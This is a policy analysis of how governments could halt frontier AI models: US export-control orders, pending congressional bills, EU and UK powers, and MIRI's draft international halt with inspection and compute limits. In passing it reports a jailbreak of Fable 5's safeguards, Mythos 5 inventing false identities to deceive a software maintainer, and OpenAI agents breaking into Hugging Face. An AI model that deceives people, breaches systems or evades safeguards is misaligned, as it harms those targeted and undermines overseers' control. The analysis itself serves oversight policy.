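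2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

Everyone in this arrangement works for the company, sits on its board or takes a fee from it, and none of them can order a halt on the government's behalf. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The White House's "SI Force" has since told frontier developers to hire their outside auditors by 31 December. The accord has no legal force, so a company that missed the deadline would apparently break its promise without breaking the law. OpenAI and Anthropic had already given outside evaluators access, so the deadline probably matters more to the other signatories.

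### How the government withdrew Fable 5

The June order relied on export controls, the rules that restrict sending sensitive technology abroad. At 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to cut off every foreign national from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were in the United States or abroad. It had launched Fable 5 three days earlier, according to *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). American export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly tell which customers were American.

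The government's letter did not describe the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known software flaws, and it said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AISI and others had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, but none had found a method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks.

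By 1 July the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and Anthropic had restored access, after less than three weeks. Zafar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the department never explained its decision, and that the restrictions came after the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Without published reasons, nobody outside the government can rule out that the order was political, though the timing does not show that it was.

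The episode shows that a government can switch off a commercial model overnight if the model runs on the company's own computers and the company obeys. It is a much weaker example of halting a system until it is shown to be safe, because Anthropic did not know what it had to show. Officials may have had good reason to keep the details secret, since publishing a jailbreak helps people use it, but they could have given the evidence privately to Anthropic or a judge. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review, so Anthropic had little hope of a quick appeal.

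### The bills in Congress

By early December, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues consider a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. In September, Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that every company should have to accept independent monitors on its premises.

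The FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced an earlier version in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it went to committee on 23 July. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version. The revised bill still relies on independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards.

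The July version of the FRONTIER Act covered any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on LessWrong. Companies with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have had to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, adds that large developers would have had to report catastrophic risks from models they used only internally, and that penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. Like any fixed compute limit, the threshold would weaken as algorithms improved. If they became three times as efficient each year, a developer could match a model at the threshold two years later with a ninth of the compute, and would no longer have to report it.

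The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three. Its sponsors, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The regulator could also make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or how much compute and other inputs they use. It could require meaningful human oversight of AI research, and Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

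*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a further "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The Secretary would get that power almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028, six months after OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher.

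The Sanders and Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. It would also pause advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

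The bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive people, to modify their own functions or to help design weapons of mass destruction. Read literally, the deception clause might forbid a model that Anthropic has already released, Mythos 5, which invented several false identities in July to deceive a software maintainer. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, so its sponsors presumably intend something narrower. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group that supports regulation, praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach".

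After the attack on Hugging Face, a bipartisan group in the House introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it judged capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Taken literally, "capable of" would let the government act before a model had caused any harm, but it could also cover a well-guarded model that was doing useful work.

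### Anthropic's draft and the burden of proof

Anthropic has been circulating its own bill, which sets a much higher threshold for government intervention. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Companies could pay the evaluators of their models, provided the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators who found such a risk would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the government would then have to prove its case in court.

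Neither of the summer's best-known cases would clearly have met this test. The jailbreak of Fable 5 exposed minor flaws, at least in the demonstration Anthropic saw. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face but caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The government would have had to persuade a judge that the next attack would be far worse and was about to happen.

The word "imminent" does not fit rare disasters well. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance each month of causing a $50 billion attack. The expected loss is $1 billion a month, and most people would want the model switched off. Yet a judge could reasonably find that an attack with a 2 per cent chance of happening this month is not imminent.

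The draft is also weaker than what Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wanted the government to be able to block models that presented "unacceptable risks", and counted automated AI research among the four areas of risk. The draft drops that area as a ground for blocking a model. Amodei compared his plan to aviation regulation, in which an aircraft maker has to satisfy the regulator before it sells a plane. Under the draft, the regulator has to satisfy a court. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The Fable 5 order supports this argument, since officials needed no judge to issue it. The order also helps explain why Anthropic might want a judge involved.

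Anthropic told Politico that its draft bill contained sensible policies it had advocated since June. It later agreed to rewrite a clause that would override some state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Amodei's principles of 30 November go well beyond the draft and would let an agency stop training as well.

The table compares these proposals with the export controls already in force. Companies can challenge most federal agency decisions in court, and the comparison is based on the assumption that Congress would not remove that right.

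| Law or proposal | Systems covered | What the government could stop | Burden of proof | What would end the stop | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls, in force | Technology that officials choose to control | Access by foreign nationals | Officials decide, and need not publish evidence | The Commerce Department lifts the order | Very limited |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Release | Developer | Approval | Federal court |
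| FRONTIER Act | In July, models above 10²⁶ operations | Dangerous models | Mainly the government, as there are no binding standards to meet | The government withdraws its order, or loses in court | Federal court |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | Release, dangerous models in an emergency, and growth that is too fast | Developer for the standards, government for an emergency order | The model meets the standards, or the emergency passes | Federal court |
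| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence, its precursors and advanced AI | Development and release | Developer | New safety rules end the pause, but the ban is permanent | Federal court, if the department refuses approval |
| Anthropic's draft | Frontier models | Release or use | Government | The government fails to prove its case, or loses on appeal | A court decides before any stop |

If neither side could prove its case, the MONITOR Act would keep the model off the market and Anthropic's draft would let it on.

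### Why the Senate talks stalled

Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a bill of their own the following week. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating it. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, their draft would have required developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and let the government block unsafe models. A company could have gone to federal court to challenge a decision to block its model.

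By the end of the month the talks had stalled. Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the two parties had not agreed on the bill. The parties were still arguing over how much power the government should have and who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, a step many safety groups opposed. In a letter to the Senate published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they asked for binding standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. These disagreements probably explain much of the delay, though the November elections also left little time. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found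 that other senators had proposed a kill switch, a ban and a separate safety bill, but that none had a date for a vote.

Cruz said the committee could still consider a bill after the elections. But by 4 December only one of the three main frontier bills, the SAFE AI Act, had sponsors from both parties, and it was still a draft in the House. Any bill that the present Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January will lapse. Democrats will then take control of Congress, which improves the prospects of the stronger bills. Those bills would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto, and Trump has resisted new safety rules.

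### State, European and British powers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that rely on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws help officials learn of dangers but were not written to let them halt a model. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that California and New York count a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths, injuries or damage would come from a single incident. A model could therefore help with a thousand separate attacks, each causing $2 million in damage, and the $2 billion total would not meet the definition.

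California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, may soon go further. On 7 December its legislators introduced bills for a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and for emergency plans to shut down unsafe systems, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). But the Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June, would override state laws on AI development for three years. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) warns that the Act could conflict with California's plans if Congress adopted it.

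Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 93 it can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's sale, or withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, which is one-tenth of the threshold in the July FRONTIER Act.

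The EU's AI Act divides the burden of proof between developers and the European Commission. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, but the Commission needs a serious and substantiated concern before it can demand further safeguards. A developer can offer binding commitments instead, or challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The Act mainly governs models on the European market. It exempts research and development before a model goes on sale, and its preamble excludes most purely internal uses.

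Britain has tested more frontier models than most countries, but its AISI tests them by agreement with developers and cannot order developers to stop. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November that humans must always keep control of AI. He has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although a parliamentary committee called for a bill in September.

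### One hacking model under three sets of rules

Suppose that in April 2027 an American company finishes training a model that can break into well-protected systems without human help. The company does not plan to sell the model, but its engineers use it to write software for training the next one. So far, the model has not attacked anyone.

Under today's export controls, the Commerce Department could forbid foreign nationals to use an AI model. In June 2026, such an order shut down Fable 5 completely because Anthropic had millions of customers to sort through. But an order like this would not stop a company from using a model internally, because the company knows which of its employees are American and could remove everyone else's access. Losing its foreign researchers might slow the work badly.

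The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and this company never seeks it. An independent monitor might discover how dangerous the model was and raise the alarm, but the licence requirement would not stop engineers from using it. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack would not have needed a licence, for the same reason.

The government could halt the model under the SAFE AI Act, but its powers would depend on how long the Act had been in force. If the Act had just become law, the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order only after finding a serious and immediate danger. The company would reply that the model had harmed nobody and was working behind several layers of security. Eighteen months later, government evaluators would test such a model before the engineers began using it. The Secretary could then base an order on the government's own evidence,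 and the regulator could require people to supervise any work the model did on its successor.

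## Whether a halt could be enforced across companies and countries

Even the strongest bill in Congress could not stop a laboratory in China. MIRI's researchers estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if only the United States paused, the closest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. A longer halt therefore requires nearly every country able to build frontier models to stop, and each will want to know that the others have stopped.

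### The fear of stopping alone

Suppose two developers in different countries each choose whether to stop or continue. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for one of them.

| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer stops | 10 | 0 |
| Developer continues | 7 | 4 |

Both do best if both stop. A developer that stops alone does worst, since it loses its business and still faces the danger. If *q* is the chance that the rival stops, stopping is the better choice when

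10*q* > 7*q* + 4(1 − *q*)

which means when *q* is above 57 per cent. Two developers who trust each other less than that will both continue, although both would rather stop. Extra rivals make it harder. If a developer has five rivals, each 90 per cent likely to stop, the chance that all five stop is only 59 per cent.

A developer that thinks the danger is small may score continuing alone at 12 instead of 7. It then does better by continuing, whether or not its rival stops, so trusting the rival is not enough reason to stop. Inspection can change this, because if inspectors catch a cheat early, the honest developer can resume before it has lost, and both score 4. If inspectors catch cheats in time with probability *d*, continuing while the rival stops is worth 12 − 8*d* on average, and stopping while the rival continues is worth 4*d*. A penalty makes cheating even less attractive.

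| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Penalty | How likely the rival must be to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | Stopping is never worthwhile |
| 50% | None | Above 50% |
| 50% | 3 points | Above 13% |
| 90% | None | Above 7% |

To enforce a halt, inspectors would have to find a secret project before it built superintelligence. Within a country, courts can also impose heavy penalties on violators. No court can do that to the United States or China, so an agreement between them would depend more on early detection.

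Two arms treaties show the value of inspection. Under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to keep at most 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads on them. Satellites could see missile silos, the two sides exchanged data, and inspectors visited bases. The United States and Russia had both met the limits by the end of 2001. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme, which was easy to hide because a weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory.

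Hidden violations would also have mattered less under START than under a halt on AI. Each side kept thousands of warheads, so a few hidden ones would have made little difference, but one hidden AI project might be enough to defeat a halt. Large data centres are about as easy to find as missile silos, but better algorithms are even harder to find than a biological laboratory.

### Why governments would start with chips

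Developers train frontier models on many thousands of specialised chips. A few companies design and make these chips, using printing machines that only ASML supplies. The data centres that house the chips can use as much electricity as a city. Governments can count chips and find data centres, but algorithms are harder to track because a researcher can memorise one and take it abroad. MIRI warns that controlling compute will become much less promising if chip production spreads to more companies and countries before controls are in place.

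Most of the proposed checks are still only designs.

| Check | What governments would learn | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns AI chips and where they are | No worldwide register, though the United States licenses some exports |
| Site inspection | Whether chips are running old models or training new ones | A design for AI, but routine at nuclear plants |
| Power monitoring | Where someone may be running an undeclared data centre | Electricity companies meter large users, but no AI treaty uses the readings |
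| Reports of large training runs | Who is training what, if developers are honest | In force in the European Union above 10²⁵ operations |
| Checks built into chips | What a chip is doing, without a visit | Early research |

None of these checks is enough by itself. A developer could hide a data centre's power use inside a large factory's, or leave a training run out of its reports. Owners could avoid remote checks by refusing to update their chips' software, so MIRI's researchers think inspectors would need physical access at first. A developer would find it harder to hide a project from all the checks at once.

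American export controls are the closest thing to chip monitoring now in force. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy with a licence. In mid-November the Commerce Department tightened the rules on chips in other countries' data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. But some chips evade the controls. Jensen Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, though he said Nvidia had complied with the controls, according to PBS News. Smuggled chips would be a bigger problem for a halt than for a policy of staying ahead of China, because a halt fails if enough of them end up in one hidden place.

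### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would require approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is very strict, at a hundredth of the threshold in the July FRONTIER Act and about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. *Taking control* proposed the same cap in 2023, when it was roughly the amount of compute used to train ChatGPT. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

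To enforce the limits, governments would first have to find the chips. Intelligence agencies and police would combine sales records, mandatory reports, power readings, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. MIRI's researchers reject tracking only new chips, which would be easier, because a hidden project could use old ones. They also reject voluntary registration, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

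The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council running the agreement, and each could use its intelligence agencies to check on the other. They would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure in return for joining, and could impose sanctions on those that refused. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions. They could then escalate to unspecified "other means" of disrupting the project, which could presumably include sabotage or force.

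MIRI's researchers leave the conditions for ending the halt open, but suggest that alignment researchers should first have been solving problems for years and agree on which methods work. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to continue development cautiously. These conditions are more specific than the "broad scientific consensus" in the 2025 statement, though someone would still have to judge whether researchers had met the standard.

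The draft is out of date in one important respect. It called for governments to stop before anyone had trained a dangerous system, because controlling how people use a finished model would require much more intrusive checks. OpenAI has since trained Astra, which may already qualify as dangerous because of its hacking ability. A treaty that limited only new training would still let people use such models for attacks or to help with forbidden research, so negotiators would now probably have to limit some uses of existing models as well.

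A halt also needs practice. *Taking control* proposes regular drills in which regulators time how long it takes to stop a training run or withdraw a model. Such drills would be useful even within one country. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September, and a drill might have revealed the fault beforehand.

### A halt, a race or sabotage

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, two MIRI researchers compare a halt with three other ways governments might respond. They rated the risks themselves.

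| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments build an "off switch" and later halt AI together | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| The US government races to build superintelligence first | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

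The ratings come from an organisation that already favoured a halt, and the low rating for the risk of war is the most doubtful. A halt would reduce that risk if the main countries joined willingly. But the draft agreement would let members disrupt a project that broke the rules, and the country running the project might fight back. The risk of war could then be close to that in the sabotage scenario.

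Deterrence by sabotage would need far less cooperation. A country that saw a rival approaching superintelligence could attack the rival's computers or data centres, and fear of such attacks might slow everyone's progress. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. This deterrence is stable only if countries can see and reach one another's projects. Security would have to stop criminals from stealing the models without keeping foreign spies out. Projects that need thousands of chips are probably visible enough today, but better algorithms would let them use fewer chips, which would make them easier to hide.

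Relying on threats of sabotage also leaves it unclear when a project must stop. A country might attack a harmless project by mistake, or wait too long because it did not know how close its rival was to a dangerous system. Inspectors would make both errors less likely, so some of the checks in MIRI's draft would be useful even to governments that preferred deterrence.

### How a fixed limit weakens

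Better algorithms would gradually defeat any fixed limit on compute. If the compute needed for a given result falls to a third each year, a result that needs an amount *C* today will need

*C* / 3^*t*

after *t* years. In four years it will need 1/81 as much. A model that takes 8.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train today, far above MIRI's limit, would then take exactly 10²⁴, and its developer would need only approval.

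Small groups of chips would become dangerous as well. If an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to perform 10²⁴. Two years from now, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about 80 days, and four years from now they could do it in nine days. If governments kept lowering the limits to match, the 16-chip limit would fall to a fifth of one H100 after four years. That is roughly the power of a good gaming computer, so governments would have to monitor people's homes. MIRI's researchers think such monitoring would be wrong even if it were possible.

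The threefold rate is uncertain. At 1.8-fold a year, the slow end of Epoch AI's range, compute needs would fall about tenfold in four years. At Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, they would fall 10,000-fold. Progress can also come in jumps. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2, almost two years of ordinary progress, and inspectors would have little warning of another such invention. But the limit would probably slow progress, because researchers could no longer test ideas in large training runs.

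### Limits on research

In reply, MIRI proposes restricting the research too. Members would forbid work that advances general AI or makes the agreement harder to verify. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence agencies. Inspectors would also check that anyone training a medium-sized model used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers could contribute to such work, few enough for governments to track.

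Even an imperfectly enforced ban on algorithmic research could help a great deal. If it slowed algorithmic progress from threefold a year to 1.3-fold, the compute needed to reach a given capability would fall by a factor of about 3 in four years instead of 81. Over ten years, it would fall by a factor of 14 instead of 59,000. A halt of a year or two could probably work without limits on research, but one lasting decades could not.

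Restricting AI research would have serious drawbacks. A method that makes a language model cheaper to train may also make a medical model cheaper, so officials would have to decide which papers people could publish and which experiments they could run. Governments already restrict some nuclear research, but many more people use machine learning for ordinary purposes. An authoritarian government could use the rules as an excuse to watch scientists it distrusted. MIRI's researchers admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and defend it here only because they think the alternative is worse.

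AI agents make enforcement harder because they can already do some of the forbidden research. If people could keep running such agents, governments would gain less by tracking a few thousand scientists. They would also have to check what the agents were doing, which would mean monitoring the everyday use of AI that the draft is meant to leave alone.

### What happens when a halt ends

The size of the jump that opponents expect at the end of a halt would depend on how much chips and algorithms improved during it. The table shows how much the available effective compute could increase over a two-year halt, under different assumptions about growth.

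| Yearly growth during the halt | Increase waiting after two years |
|---|---|
| Chips 3-fold, algorithms 3-fold | 81-fold |
| Chips 3-fold, algorithms 1.3-fold | 15-fold |
| Chips 1.2-fold, algorithms 1.3-fold | 2.4-fold |

In the first row, the halt does not make AI more capable, since the same growth would have reached 81-fold by then without it. But developers would make the gain within months instead of over two years, leaving less time to notice problems. The objection is therefore strong against a halt that ignores chips and research, but much weaker against one that limits both.

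Governments could also end a halt gradually. If they tripled the training limit every six months, developers would take two years to reach an 81-fold increase, and regulators could stop raising it if something went wrong. This would fail if the agreement collapsed, because the first country to leave could start using its stored chips at once and the others would have little time to respond. If governments dismantled the chips and their factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but people would lose the AI they already use. MIRI's researchers prefer to keep the chips and rely on monitoring, so their plan depends on inspectors noticing quickly and governments acting on what they find.

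### Rivals and the first talks with China

Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than a year ahead of China's, but the gap in chips may be much wider. Scott Bessent told CNBC in November that Chinese chips were "probably many years behind", though as an official defending American policy he had reason to say so. If he is right, access to American chips would be a valuable thing for Washington to offer China in return for a halt. For now, Amodei and the Trump administration want to keep the export controls on chips.

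Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are probably only months behind the best models. A halt could prevent companies from training better ones, but no agreement could control the copies people had already downloaded.

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI accidents, but not about stopping AI. On 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan, in talks that did not cover chip controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The two countries held their first AI dialogue as part of that month's trade negotiations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). During Xi Jinping's state visit a few days later, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents and to talk again in November. They use different names for the subject of the talks, which the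 White House calls "super intelligence" and Beijing calls AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

By mid-November, public statements had not explained who would staff the hotline or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Governments can also warn each other only about what they know. In July, OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended to realise that its own agents were responsible. Bessent's plans for the dialogue include sharing methods of testing models before release, but no commitment to slow down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)).

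Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said the two did agree that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He described no way of checking this, which would be hard because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, a few weeks before their trade truce runs out on 10 January (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

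China has also been preparing for AI emergencies at home. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues point out in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026) that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In April 2025, Xi called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Guidelines issued that September sort incidents into four severity levels and tell companies how to prepare for, detect, handle and recover from them. Developers must also register public-facing models and pass a security assessment before release.

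But most of these rules concern harmful content and ordinary security. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to also require tests for catastrophic risks, along with safety measures that companies commit to in advance. China's preparations are good evidence that its leaders take the danger seriously, and the preparations would help them carry out a halt at home, but they give little reason to think China would let American inspectors into its data centres.

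Britain hopes to widen the talks when it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. Burnham wants other countries to adopt his principle of human control, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He told MPs that AISI had written to him the day before about AI companies using AI to build their next models, and he read out its warning of "evidence that this is accelerating development" (Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

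EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. These measures resemble the first stage of MIRI's plan, in which countries become more open with one another before they accept limits, but none of them would halt AI development. The G20 is a sensible place to pursue the Compact because both the United States and China belong to it. Trump has already rejected Burnham's push for global rules, according to Stan's *'Rise to this moment'* (2026), so the Compact may have to begin as voluntary promises.
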